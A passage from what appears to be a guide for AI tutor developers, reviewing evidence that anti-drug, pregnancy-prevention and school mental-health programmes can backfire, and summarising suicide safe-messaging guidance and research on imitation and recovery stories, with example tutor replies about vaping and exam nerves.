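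In response to its early results, the campaign switched in October 2002 to harder-hitting advertisements about the harm marijuana does and began to pretest every television advertisement. The increase in starting marijuana use appeared after this change. If warnings make drug use look common, a more memorable warning could make it look even more common. A pretest will miss this effect unless researchers also ask viewers how many of their peers they think use marijuana. In *Avoiding the Boomerang*, Fishbein, Zimmer and colleagues had 3,608 students judge 30 anti-drug advertisements on how effective and realistic they seemed, how much they taught and what emotions they aroused. A viewer can rate an advertisement highly on all of these and still think that marijuana use is common.

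### What people do and what people approve of

A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do. Psychologists distinguish it from an injunctive norm, which is a belief about what most people approve of. When a bad habit is common, the two push in opposite directions, and a speaker who complains about how common it is may strengthen the wrong one. *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* lists campaigns about drugs, alcohol and teenage suicide among those that do this. (The rules for speaking about suicide have their own section.)

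Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested the idea in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were taking fossil wood. According to the park's signs, thefts came to 14 tons a year. The researchers placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and varied the sign at the entrance. When they told visitors that many past visitors had removed wood, people took 19 of 240 pieces (7.9%). When they asked visitors not to remove any, people took 5 of 300 (1.7%). Losses were about 5% with each of two gentler signs, one with a request to leave the wood and the other with a statement that the vast majority of visitors had left it.

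The experiment does not show that the sign about thieves increased theft, though popular accounts often treat it as proof. Every path had a sign, and the difference between 7.9% and 5% could be chance. A single family could also have taken several of the 19 pieces. The experiment does support asking people not to do something over telling them how many others do it.

A second experiment, on household electricity, included people who were already behaving well. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, read the meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and left notes on the doors giving each household's daily use and the neighbourhood average. Households that had been using more than average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day. Those that had been using less raised theirs by 0.89, from about 10.4, apparently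 because they treated the average as a target.

Half of the homes got the same figures with a hand-drawn face, smiling if they had used less than average and frowning if they had used more. The low users who got a smile did not significantly increase their use (the rise was 0.24), so the sign of approval had apparently removed the backfire effect.

The rise of 0.89 is less convincing on its own than it looks. A home that uses unusually little electricity one fortnight, perhaps because the family was away, will tend to use more the next, even without a note. This should affect homes with and without the smile equally, so comparing them is fairer. After the first note, their increases differed by 0.65 kilowatt-hours, which could be chance, judging by the published test statistics. By the last reading, about four weeks after the first note, the difference was 0.88, roughly at the usual threshold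 for statistical significance.

Later use of the method has been encouraging. In a 2018 retrospective, Schultz and colleagues report that the company Opower sends energy reports that combine the comparison with a sign of approval to more than 60 million households. In randomised trials, the reports cut energy use by an average of 2% to 5%. Some politically conservative households that used a lot of electricity used even more after getting a report, perhaps because they did not want to be like the neighbours in the comparison. Schultz and colleagues also describe early evidence that people can be drawn to a behaviour that is still rare if they hear that it is spreading quickly.

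Schultz and colleagues apply their result to student drinking. Telling students that most of their peers have "four or fewer drinks when they party" may restrain the heavy drinkers, but a student who does not drink learns that not drinking is unusual. Most students overestimate how much others drink, but estimates of the share who underestimate it range from a fifth to nearly half. These students learn from an accurate figure that drinking is more common than they thought.

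### A doll that was meant to put girls off pregnancy

A programme can also go wrong because of what it has young people practise. Schools in many countries lend teenagers an infant simulator, a doll that cries until they feed, rock or change it, and that records how well they care for it. The experience is meant to be tiring enough to persuade them to delay having a baby.

*Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy* (Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of an Australian version in 57 Perth schools. The researchers randomly assigned 28 schools to the programme and 29 to ordinary health lessons. In the programme schools, 1,267 girls aged 13 to 15 had sessions with a school nurse, filled in a workbook, watched a documentary about teenage mothers and looked after the doll for a weekend. The comparison group had 1,567 girls. The researchers followed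 both groups to the age of 20 through hospital and abortion clinic records, so the results do not depend on self-reporting.

By then 8% of the girls in the programme had given birth, compared with 4% of the others, and 9% had had an abortion, compared with 6%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of pregnancy was 1.36 times as high in the programme group (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67). Brinkman told Intagliata in *Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program Actually Promotes It* that the team had expected either a benefit or no difference.

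Nobody knows why this happened. Barclay (2016), in *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies*, reports two guesses from earlier research: some girls may have thought a real baby would be easier than the doll, and others may have enjoyed the attention. The first guess is plausible, because a girl who gets through the weekend has practised looking after a baby and found that she can do it, and she returns the doll on Monday. The documentary might also have made teenage motherhood seem more common, although it was presumably meant to show how hard it is. Every girl in the programme received every part of it, so the trial cannot show which part did the harm, if any did.

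Realityworks, which makes the dolls, called the findings "junk science" and complained that the schools had not used its full curriculum, according to *Robotic 'Infant Simulators' Actually Promote Teen Pregnancy, Study Finds* (Herold, 2017). Its chief executive told The Takeaway that the trial had tested the researchers' own "adaptation" (*Sex Ed Study*, 2016). That is a fair point about the product as sold, and the full curriculum might do better, but the objection is not evidence that it does. No earlier randomised trial had objectively measured the effect of such programmes on pregnancy, according to The Lancet's press release, *Baby simulator programme may make teenage girls more, not less, likely to become pregnant* (2016).

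A more serious problem is that, although chance decided which schools got the dolls, the girls could decline to take part. In the programme schools 58% of those eligible joined, compared with 45% in the others. If a weekend with a doll attracted girls who already liked the idea of a baby, the programme group would have had more pregnancies even if the doll did nothing. This may have happened, since Barclay's figures show that 59% of the programme girls had already been responsible for a baby, compared with 52% of the others. The comparison girls also came from better-off families. But slightly more of them had already had sex (18% compared with 15%), which should have raised their pregnancy rate.

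The Lancet reports that adjusting for social background and education did not change the findings. The direction stayed the same, but the estimate shrank from a raw ratio of about 1.55 (17% pregnant compared with 11%) to 1.36. Adjustment cannot account for unmeasured differences, such as how much a girl wanted a baby. The trial is therefore strong evidence that this programme did not prevent pregnancies, and moderate evidence that it caused some.

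### How often prevention programmes backfire

These two programmes are famous because they went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often others do. *The Best of Practices, the Worst of Practices* notes that a US government report recommended a moratorium on drug prevention in schools as early as 1973, after many programmes had been found to have negative effects. Programmes later moved from giving facts towards teaching pupils to resist social pressure.

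The most direct count comes from *Evaluating the potential negative effects of school-based prevention programs* (2017), a review of research up to the start of 2013 on alcohol and drug programmes for adolescents. Of 93 eligible articles, ten reported a harmful effect, usually an increase in alcohol or drug use. The true risk of a programme backfiring could be lower than this 11%, because researchers who measure many outcomes will sometimes find a harmful result by chance, or higher, because others never look for harm or do not publish it. Biallas (2022), in *Adverse and other unintended consequences of setting based interventions*, reviewed work on preventing illegal drug use and found that researchers who mentioned harms mostly did so as an afterthought. The harm they reported most often was increased drug use, and the explanations they discussed mainly concerned social norms.

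Some programmes succeed at what they teach but also change what pupils think is normal. According to *Integrated Education Models for Addressing Substance Use Among Schoolchildren*, an American programme called Project SUCCESS convinced pupils that alcohol and marijuana were more harmful than they had thought. But compared with other pupils, they came to see drinking as more normal and more supported by their peers. A quiz on the dangers of alcohol would have shown only the improvement. Another programme, Project ALERT, had limited effects in some schools and increased substance use in others, so a good result in one place does not guarantee one elsewhere.

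Disappointing programs more often have no effect than make things worse. The next section covers trials of school lessons on mental health, which raise the same question about harm.

### Warnings that seem to have worked

The anti-drug campaign did better after it relaunched as Above the Influence. *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) compared how much the campaign advertised in 210 American media markets with pupils' drug use there between 2006 and 2008. Girls in eighth grade, who are about 13, used less marijuana where there was more advertising. The study found no clear relationship for boys or older pupils. Measuring advertising by market avoids the problem that teenagers who are curious about drugs may remember more of the ads, but a benefit in one group out of several could be due to chance.

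The evidence on smoking is more encouraging. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration launched The Real Cost, a campaign themed "Every cigarette costs you something". Its advertisements showed what smoking does to a person's looks, how addiction takes away control, and which toxic chemicals smoke contains. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people who had never smoked. The odds of starting were 30% lower among those who had seen the advertisements often than among those who had seen few or none (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.91).

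Farrelly and colleagues estimate that the campaign kept about 350,000 young people from starting smoking by March 2016, assuming that the advertisements caused the whole difference. The study relied on what young people remembered seeing, and could not randomly assign them to see the advertisements. If those who remembered the advertisements were simply more cautious, they might also have been less likely to start using marijuana. Exposure to the campaign did not predict starting marijuana, which supports the result. The evaluation of the anti-drug campaign used much the same methods, so anyone who accepts this study should also take that evaluation's unfavourable marijuana results seriously.

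An earlier campaign in Florida, called "truth", shows how easily a campaign can look more effective than it was when smoking is already falling. According to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, youth smoking fell by 31.3% during the campaign and kept falling, more slowly, for some years after it ended, so some of the initial drop would probably have happened anyway.

The Real Cost focused on the harm smoking does, much as the marijuana advertisements focused on drugs, so warnings about harm do not always backfire. It may have helped that its advertisements emphasized harms a teenager would notice soon, or that the government had tested drafts on young people. The campaigns differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

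### Answering a 14-year-old about vaping

An AI tutor can adapt its answer to what the pupil has just typed, whereas a television campaign has to send the same message to daily smokers and people who have never thought of smoking. None of the studies above tested vaping advice or a chatbot, so what follows applies their results to a new case.

The tutor first has to decide whether to mention how many teenagers vape. If a pupil asks what is in a vape, the tutor should leave the number out. If a pupil thinks that everyone vapes, it is useful to say truthfully that most people their age do not, because this corrects the belief that was associated with starting marijuana in the American survey. The tutor can also ask the pupil to guess the number first. If the true figure is 10%, a pupil who guesses 60% will find it reassuring, but one who guesses 2% will learn that vaping is five times as common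 as they thought, so the tutor has no reason to volunteer it. If this pupil asks for the number, the tutor should still give it honestly, and can add that 90 out of 100 people their age do not vape.

However common vaping is, the tutor should avoid calling it "an epidemic" or saying it is "spreading fast", since a rising trend may be attractive in itself. It should also express approval of not vaping, like the smiling face shown to households that were already saving electricity.

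The second decision is how much detail to include. A tutor can explain why nicotine is addictive without listing flavours, describing devices or saying how pupils hide them from teachers. No study described here has measured how much harm such details do, but the pupil did not ask for them, and they are useful mainly to someone who wants to start vaping. A pupil who already vapes needs different information, such as what withdrawal feels like and who can help, and will look for it elsewhere if the tutor refuses to discuss the subject.

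Suppose a boy of 14 types that everyone in his year is vaping, and asks if it is really that bad. This invented answer is well meant:

> Teen vaping is a huge problem and it's growing fast, so it's great that you asked! Millions of young people now vape. Many start with sweet flavours like mango or bubblegum, and the newest vapes are small enough to hide up a sleeve in class. Nicotine is highly addictive and can harm the developing brain. You'll probably be offered a vape soon, so be strong and say no!

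Only the sentence about nicotine answers his question. The rest confirms that everyone is doing it, adds that more people soon will be, and tells him what to try and where to put it. Even the advice to say no comes with a prediction that vaping is on its way to him. A better answer would be:

> In surveys, most people your age don't vape, though it can seem like everyone does because you notice the people who do. Most vapes contain nicotine, which is addictive. People who get hooked often feel irritable and find it hard to concentrate until they vape again, and they have to keep paying for it. Vaping can also irritate your lungs, and scientists don't know all the long-term effects yet. If you don't vape, that's a good choice, and you don't owe anyone a reason. If you vape and want to stop, a school nurse or a doctor can help.

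This answer mentions how common vaping is only because he raised it. It describes harms he would notice within weeks, as The Real Cost did, and allows for the possibility that he vapes himself. The developer has to check the claim about surveys against recent figures for the pupil's country and age group, and drop it where it is not true. Even where it is true, a boy whose friends all vape may not believe it, and would then have less reason to believe the part about nicotine. The tutor could tell him that all his friends may well vape, but most people his age don't.

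The third decision concerns role-play, which a chatbot can offer at any moment. Before it does, the developer should write down what the pupil will be practising. If the tutor plays a friend with a vape and argues well, the pupil spends ten minutes reading good reasons to try one. A game in which the pupil plays someone addicted to nicotine and beats the cravings in five turns could teach that giving up is easy, much as a weekend with a doll may have taught some girls that they could manage a baby. A safer exercise is short, starts after the offer has been made, and has the pupil practise refusing or leaving in their own words. The tutor should suggest it only to a pupil who has said that somebody is pressuring them, because it implies to anyone else that such offers are normal at 14.

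## Teaching about feelings and mental illness

A pupil who reads about anxiety or depression has to judge whether the description fits them, whereas one who reads about vaping already knows whether they vape. Some of the description nearly always fits, because everyone is worried, sad or tired at times. Schools teach the subject so that pupils who are ill will recognise it and ask for help, but a healthy pupil could learn to see an ordinary bad week as an illness. In two large English trials, some lessons may have left pupils feeling slightly worse, and researchers disagree about why.

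### Two courses for 13- and 14-year-olds

*Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports on AWARE, a cluster trial in 153 English secondary schools with 12,166 pupils aged 13 and 14. Schools were randomly assigned to one of two courses or to carry on as usual. The Guide, a Canadian course, trains teachers to give six lessons on common mental disorders, stigma and where to find support. Youth Aware of Mental Health has five lessons, in which an outside instructor uses role play and pupils discuss everyday dilemmas. Both courses had done well in earlier trials abroad.

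At first The Guide achieved its main aim. Three to six months after the lessons began, its pupils knew more about mental health than pupils in the comparison schools (effect size 0.26) and were more inclined to seek help if they needed it (0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). By the second follow-up, 9 to 12 months after the lessons ended, the gain in knowledge had shrunk to 0.10 and the overall gain in help-seeking had disappeared. The pupils now reported more emotional difficulties (0.09, interval 0.03 to 0.15) and lower life satisfaction (−0.08, interval −0.13 to −0.02). Youth Aware of Mental Health had no clear effect on emotional difficulties at the first follow-up, but its pupils also reported more of them at the second (0.08, interval 0.02 to 0.14).

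These effects are tiny for any one child. The average pupil who took The Guide reported more difficulties than about 54% of the comparison pupils; if the course had no effect, the figure would be 50%. No teacher could see that difference in a classroom, but a government might give such a course to every pupil in the country. The Mental Elf's *AWARE and INSPIRE* describes a simulation in which every pupil takes a course with a harmful effect of 0.1. If the effect is real, the course would push another 22 pupils over the diagnostic threshold for emotional difficulties in an average secondary school, and roughly 63,000 across the UK's state schools.

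Deighton and colleagues advised English schools against both courses, at least until researchers know more about the risk. They did not claim to have proved harm, since pupils might just have become better at noticing and reporting difficulties. But Youth Aware of Mental Health had shown no overall benefit on its main outcome, and after a year little benefit remained from The Guide except slightly better knowledge and slightly less stigma. Because the benefits were so small, even a possible lasting harm was reason enough to advise against the courses.

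The harm is uncertain. Emotional difficulties a year later were one of many secondary outcomes. The two courses gave almost the same figure, but these results are not independent because the researchers compared both courses with the same schools. If pupils in those schools happened to have a good year, both courses would look harmful. Pupils on both courses also reported somewhat better quality of life on a separate questionnaire, which asks about worry and sadness among other things. That would be surprising if their mood had really declined.

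### Five minutes of mindfulness or relaxation a day

The sister trial, INSPIRE, covered 20,489 younger pupils in 213 schools. *Effectiveness of school mental health and wellbeing promotion* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compared usual practice with three programmes that school staff delivered. Two took five minutes a day, one for mindfulness (paying calm attention to one's thoughts and sensations) and the other for relaxation. The third, Strategies for Safety and Wellbeing, was eight lessons on personal safety, managing mental health and finding support.

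Neither daily exercise had a significant overall effect on emotional difficulties. The researchers then estimated the results for pupils who did a moderate or high amount of practice. In the table, a minus sign means fewer difficulties.

| Exercise and age | Overall effect (95% interval) | Moderate / high practice, in percentile points | Official advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness, 8 to 10 | 0.002 (−0.08 to 0.08) | +13 / +19 | Not recommended |
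| Mindfulness, 11 to 13 | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.05) | −38 / −42 | Promising if regular |
| Relaxation, 8 to 10 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) | −44 / −43 | Promising if regular |
| Relaxation, 11 to 13 | −0.10 (−0.24 to 0.02) | +25 / +30 | Not recommended |

The advice seems to be that mindfulness suits older children and relaxation suits younger ones. It rests largely on the practice figures, which are much less reliable than the overall effects. Nobody assigned pupils to practise more or less, so the figures depend on a statistical estimate of which comparison pupils would have practised a lot if their school had offered the exercise.

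Some of the figures are hard to believe. The model put 70% of the older pupils in the group that had at least a moderate amount of relaxation, and estimated that their difficulties rose by 25 percentile points, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. Yet older pupils in the relaxation schools did slightly better overall than the comparison pupils. For both to be true, the 30% who did less relaxation would have had to improve by nearly two standard deviations, an enormous effect for a few minutes of breathing and stretching. In AWARE, the same method suggested that Youth Aware of Mental Health greatly reduced difficulties in pupils who had all five lessons. The other pupils in that analysis had no lessons, so the overall effect should also have been large, but it was 0.02. Deighton and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and a developer should not use them to choose an exercise.

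The effects seemed to differ between groups of pupils. Among the younger children, mindfulness seemed to help girls more than boys at first. Nine to twelve months after the programme, children in the mindfulness schools who had special educational needs or earlier symptoms had more difficulties than those who had neither. Relaxation seemed to help younger children from ethnic minorities more than white children. Among the older pupils, both exercises seemed to help those who already had emotional difficulties more than those who did not. The researchers tested eight characteristics of pupils and schools for each programme, in two age groups and at two follow-ups, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

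Strategies for Safety and Wellbeing is the only programme that Deighton and colleagues recommend without conditions on how often schools use it. They recommend it only for primary schools. It raised younger children's intention to seek help by 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.18), though the gain did not last. Life satisfaction did not fall. However, they do not list emotional difficulties, the measure on which The Guide did badly, among the outcomes for this programme.

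### How often school programmes have a negative outcome

*Scoping review* (Guzman-Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues, 2025) looked for harm in trials of school programmes based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. The review defines potential harm as worsening on some measure, or a medical event such as a hospital stay, that the programme might plausibly have caused. It says "potential" because a mild or passing dip in wellbeing may not harm anyone.

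Ten of the 112 programmes (9%) had at least one negative outcome. Negative outcomes were more common in studies with a lower risk of bias: 2 of the 75 studies with a high risk, 4 of the 30 with some concerns, and 5 of the 15 with a low risk. All ten programmes were universal, meaning whole classes took them whether or not the pupils had problems. Researchers recorded serious events such as suicidal thoughts in three of the 112 programmes, but none linked these events to the programme.

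In *Avoiding erroneous decisions*, Bonell, Rose‐Clarke and colleagues (2026) think chance could explain why a third of the best studies found harm. One of them, Jessica Deighton, led the English trials. A trial that measures ten unrelated outcomes, with no true effect on any of them, has about a 22% chance of at least one statistically significant result in the harmful direction. Some of the trials also found benefits. In one, boys became more impulsive, but pupils as a whole had fewer suicidal thoughts.

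Andrews and Foulkes (2026), in *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions*, reply that they have only described harm as a possibility, and point to a newer review that found potential harm in 29% of studies. Counting the trials with any bad result cannot settle whether these interventions cause harm. Bonell and colleagues are right that pooling every trial's results for depression and anxiety would be a better test, but pooling would still hide harm to a minority of students if their classmates benefited.

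The trials' researchers gave various explanations, according to Guzman-Holst and colleagues. Some pointed out that teenagers' mood tends to worsen with age anyway, but that does not explain why the comparison pupils did better. Others suspected the content of the programmes. One American programme taught teenagers to notice their negative thoughts but did not teach them to challenge those thoughts until the last few sessions. Those who began with mild symptoms of depression ended with more of the beliefs that go with depression.

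### Four explanations for the same result

In 2023 Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that efforts to raise awareness of mental illness may increase how much of it people report, an idea they called the prevalence inflation hypothesis. They suggested that people may report real symptoms they used to overlook, which is mostly a good thing, or may come to report milder distress as a sign of disorder.

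A lesson that leads students to believe they have an anxiety disorder could become self-fulfilling. *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm* (Sandra and Inzlicht, 2026) describes people who decide they have an anxiety disorder and start avoiding whatever makes them anxious, which confirms the belief and can bring on new symptoms. A boy who skips a presentation because he thinks he has a disorder never finds out that he could have managed it.

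Foulkes, Guzman Holst and Andrews (2025), in *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions*, add explanations that need no change in what counts as illness. Pupils may dwell on their feelings after a lesson has drawn attention to them, especially if the lesson offers no good way to deal with them. They may also affect one another, by going over their worries with friends or by comparing themselves with classmates who seem to be coping. The explanations make different predictions:

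| Explanation | What researchers would see if it were right |
|---|---|
| Pupils report difficulties better | Self-reports rise soon after the lessons, but parents, teachers and clinicians notice no change |
| Pupils read ordinary distress as illness | More pupils say they have a disorder at the same level of symptoms, and those who do get worse later |
| Pupils dwell on their feelings | Brooding increases first and symptoms follow, whether or not the pupil thinks they are ill |
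| Pupils affect one another | The same lesson does more harm in a class than to a pupil who takes it alone |

The timing of the results in AWARE counts somewhat against the explanation that pupils reported more difficulties because they had become better at reporting them. Pupils taught The Guide had the most knowledge at the first follow-up, when Deighton and colleagues reported no rise in difficulties. The rise appeared later, after more than half of the gain in knowledge had faded. A slower process, such as brooding or avoidance, would fit this timing better, but so would chance.

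Few trials collected the data that the table calls for. Foulkes and colleagues recommend measuring pupils at least twice before a programme and twice after it, and testing its components separately, with enough pupils to see who gets worse (the section on testing covers how many are needed). A trial could also compare pupils who take a lesson alone on a computer with pupils who take the same lesson in class, which would be the most useful comparison for anyone designing an AI tutor.

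### What experiments have found since

Short experiments have mostly tested whether people start to read ordinary distress as illness. *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts* (Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues) reviews eleven studies from 2010 to 2025. In one, people saw an invented social media post in which someone disclosed their anxiety. Those whose post described anxiety as normal and common were more likely to say they might have an anxiety disorder, now or in the future, than those whose post called it rare and severe. They did not report feeling more anxious. In another, people who had read a broad definition of trauma were more likely to call watching a violent film clip a trauma, but the clip had not distressed them more.

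The clearest recent test concerns attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 215 people aged 18 to 25 with no psychiatric diagnosis to half-hour workshops. The ADHD workshop covered symptoms and "hidden signs", showed a video of a well-known advocate, and asked people to write about whether their own experiences might be ADHD. A comparison workshop covered sleep and dreams.

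All participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The share who gave a 3 or more rose from 28% to 58% after the ADHD workshop and hardly changed after the sleep workshop. A week later, it was still 52% in the ADHD group, compared with 30% in the sleep group. The symptoms people reported had not increased. The change in belief is less dramatic than these figures suggest, because a 3 is the midpoint of the scale and may mean only that someone was no longer sure. The study also included people whose screening questionnaire scores suggested some risk of ADHD, so a few of these beliefs may have been correct.

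A third group had the ADHD workshop with two additions. They first spent ten minutes learning about the nocebo effect, in which expecting symptoms leads people to notice or develop them, and afterwards wrote about what else could explain their experiences. Their share rose only from 26% to 41%, and a week later it was 35%, no longer distinguishable from the sleep group's. Sandra and colleagues cannot say which addition made the difference, but both take little effort, and neither changed the information about ADHD.

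Mental health content sometimes changes how people feel, too. In two experiments with 882 British adults aged 18 to 24, *The impact of mental health-related social media posts* compared posts from mental health charities with posts from cycling charities. People who saw the mental health posts reported more anxiety afterwards and counted more kinds of experience as disorders. The effects were small, and the rise in momentary anxiety was larger in people who were already anxious.

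A short lesson can change how people label themselves in less than an hour. It is much less certain whether the label then makes them worse, because the experiments lasted a week at most and the school trials did not track labels. Nearly all the experiments used adults. Forskning.fi's *Can Awareness Backfire?* describes the hypothesis as untested and outlines a Finnish project that will study it in adolescents until 2030.

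### What carries over to a one-to-one tutor

A pupil alone with an AI tutor has no classmates to compare themselves with or be embarrassed by. They have usually chosen to ask, whereas school lessons are compulsory. If the harm in AWARE came from the classroom setting, a tutor may avoid most of it.

Mislabelling and dwelling can also happen outside the classroom. Sandra and Inzlicht expect AI chatbots to amplify the harms of awareness campaigns, though they do not test this. A chatbot can discuss the same subject indefinitely, so a pupil could go over the same worry with it every evening, as they might with a friend who always agrees that things are terrible. Pupils who ask about anxiety are also likely to be more anxious than average, like the people the charity posts affected most.

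Suppose a 15-year-old girl who is revising chemistry types that she feels sick before every exam, and asks if this means she has an anxiety disorder. The tutor could reply:

> Feeling nervous before exams isn't a disorder by itself. Most people get nervous before something that matters to them, and it can give you a racing heart or an upset stomach. It usually fades once the exam starts, or soon after. If the worry goes on for weeks, or makes you miss exams or other things you want to do, it's a good idea to talk to a parent, a school nurse or a doctor, because there are treatments that help. Do you want to try a timed question now, so the exam feels more familiar?

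The reply describes ordinary nerves before it mentions anything clinical. *Public awareness of mental illness* (Haslam and Tse, 2024) argues that people have become better at recognising mental illness but may have become worse at recognising its absence, and the girl is asking for help with the latter. The tutor then tells her when to seek help, based on how long the worry lasts and what it stops her doing. This keeps the main benefit of The Guide. A list of symptoms such as poor sleep, tense muscles and trouble concentrating would also describe many of her classmates in exam week.

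The tutor should tell her that nerves are common, and give figures for anxiety disorders only if she asks. A well-meaning tutor might say that these disorders are very common at her age so that she feels less alone, but in the experiment with the invented post, calling anxiety common led people to suspect that they had a disorder.

Offering a timed question gives her something to do about the feeling, whereas the American programme taught teenagers to notice bad thoughts long before it taught them what to do next. It also ends the conversation about her feelings unless she wants to continue. None of the studies above tested this reply or anything like it, so a developer should check what pupils conclude from it.

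The opposite mistake is to reassure a girl who is ill. The tutor can't rule out an anxiety disorder from the two sentences she has written, so the reply doesn't tell her that she does not have one. If she answers that she has missed two mock exams and has slept badly for a month, the tutor should stop describing her nerves as ordinary. It still should not diagnose her, but it can say that this is worth getting help with and offer to help her work out what to tell the school nurse. If she mentions hurting herself or wanting to die, the rules in the next section apply.

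A developer may also be tempted to have the tutor ask every pupil about their mood at the start of each session, or teach a short lesson on anxiety during exam season. Either would turn private answers into a universal programme for millions of pupils who had only asked about chemistry. The English trials give no good reason to expect this to help, and some reason to fear a small harm.

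## Speaking about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders

A badly worded answer about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders will leave most pupils unharmed but could endanger the few already at risk, whereas the anxiety lessons in English schools risked a small harm to many. Journalists face the same problem, because some readers imitate a suicide they read about. Health organisations have therefore drawn up rules for safe messaging, which means speaking publicly about suicide and related subjects without prompting imitation. The developer of an AI tutor can start from those rules, but has to decide how they apply to a conversation with one pupil.

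Anyone who is thinking about suicide or self-harm, or struggling with eating, can get help from a doctor or a crisis line. People in the US and Canada can call or text 988, and people in the UK and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

### What the World Health Organization advises

The main international guidance is the World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), written mainly for the media but also for anyone else who speaks publicly about suicide. *Suicide and The Role of The Media*, a brief by Niederkrotenthaler and Reidenberg for the International Association for Suicide Prevention, still tells journalists to follow it.

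Most of the rules are meant to prevent a particular inference. WHO explains some of these inferences, and the others in the table are what a vulnerable reader would most plausibly conclude if a writer broke the rule.

| Advice | What a reader might otherwise conclude |
|---|---|
| Don't make suicide seem a normal reaction to difficulties | Many people in my position do this |
| Don't present it as a solution | It would end my problems |
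| Don't reduce a death to one cause | The same thing happened to me, so I might do it too |
| Don't glorify the person or quote their last messages | People would admire me, or finally understand me |
| Don't make it the top story or keep repeating it | This is happening everywhere |
| Do explain the facts about suicide and its prevention | Nobody could have stopped it |
| Do tell stories of people who coped | Nobody gets through this |
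| Do say where to find help | There is nobody I can talk to |

The rules against describing methods and places exist for a different reason. Those details make an attempt easier to copy, whether or not the reader infers anything from them.

Following one of these rules can lead a writer to break another. A writer trying not to blame a death on one cause may say that nobody will ever know why it happened, which makes suicide seem inexplicable and therefore impossible to prevent. WHO's account avoids both mistakes by explaining that several things go wrong for a person at the same time, and that support at the right moment may prevent a death. Even an accurate risk factor needs this context. *Crafting safe and effective suicide prevention media messages* describes a 2003 workshop at which American experts warned against stressing the link with depression too heavily, because viewers could conclude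 that suicide is the inevitable result of depression.

Calling a suicide "successful" implies that death was a good outcome, and saying someone "committed" suicide implies a crime, so WHO prefers "died by suicide". It also prefers "increasing suicide rates" to "epidemic".

WHO advises writers to lead with facts and avoid repeating myths, because people tend to remember the myth. Its own guidance nonetheless ends with a list of myths, each followed by the facts. The experiments on corrections described earlier found that mentioning a false claim while correcting it does little harm, but they measured what people believed, and WHO is worried about what vulnerable readers do. It cites research in which suicides rose after repeated stories that described methods and reinforced misconceptions, though this doesn't show how much the misconceptions contributed. A tutor can usually state the fact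 alone. But if a pupil types that people who talk about suicide never go through with it, the tutor has to say plainly that this is untrue, because the pupil may be deciding whether to take a friend seriously.

### The evidence that people imitate suicides

Researchers call the imitation of a publicised suicide the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel, whose hero takes his own life. The evidence stayed anecdotal until 1974, when the sociologist David Phillips compared American suicide figures with newspaper front pages. According to WHO, suicides rose in 26 of the 33 months in which a suicide made the front page. If the coverage had made no difference, one would expect a rise in about half.

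*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is the best summary of later work. It pools studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media reports, over no more than two months. After reports of a celebrity's suicide, total suicides were 13% higher (rate ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.18, 14 studies). When the reports named the method, deaths by that method were 30% higher (1.30, interval 1.18 to 1.44, 11 studies).

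These studies compare whole populations, so they cannot show whether the people who died had seen the coverage. The results varied widely between studies, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that researchers had published striking results more readily than dull ones. Something else, such as bad economic news, might also have raised suicides in the same weeks, but that would not explain why deaths by the reported method rose most. This pattern is the strongest reason to think imitation is real. WHO also points out that no matching fall follows, so the extra deaths do not seem to be ones that would have happened slightly later anyway.

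By contrast, each additional article of general reporting about suicide was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides (rate ratio 1.002, interval 0.997 to 1.008), which could easily be chance. Only five studies contributed, and most followed the population for about a day. Their articles ranged from sensational stories to discussions of prevention, so harmful and helpful effects may have cancelled out. Still, the evidence for leaving out methods and taking care with celebrity suicides is much stronger than the evidence for avoiding the subject.

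An AI tutor can become part of the news coverage of a suicide, even though each reply reaches only one pupil. The day after a famous singer's suicide, for example, thousands of pupils may ask the same product what happened, and it may give each of them details that a careful newspaper left out.

### Stories about people who came through a crisis

If people imitate suicides, they might also imitate recoveries. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to take his own life when others remind him that he has alternatives.

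*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled randomised trials in which adults read or watched either a story of hope and recovery or something unrelated, such as an article about a building project. The main analysis covered 569 people considered vulnerable, in most trials because they scored above the middle of the group for suicidal thoughts or had symptoms of depression. Those who got the recovery story had slightly lower scores for suicidal thinking afterwards (effect size −0.22, interval −0.39 to −0.04).

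Participants were randomly assigned to stories, which makes the comparison fairer than in the research on imitation. But the trials measured thoughts and attitudes, not deaths, and for four weeks at most. Among all participants, vulnerable or not, the effect was close to zero (−0.06, interval −0.24 to 0.11), and the stories did not clearly make vulnerable people more willing to seek help (0.14, interval −0.15 to 0.43). Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had planned to compare people by vulnerability, but later made the vulnerable group the main analysis. They also ran all the trials themselves, in Austria and Australia, and Niederkrotenthaler co-led the writing of WHO's guidance.

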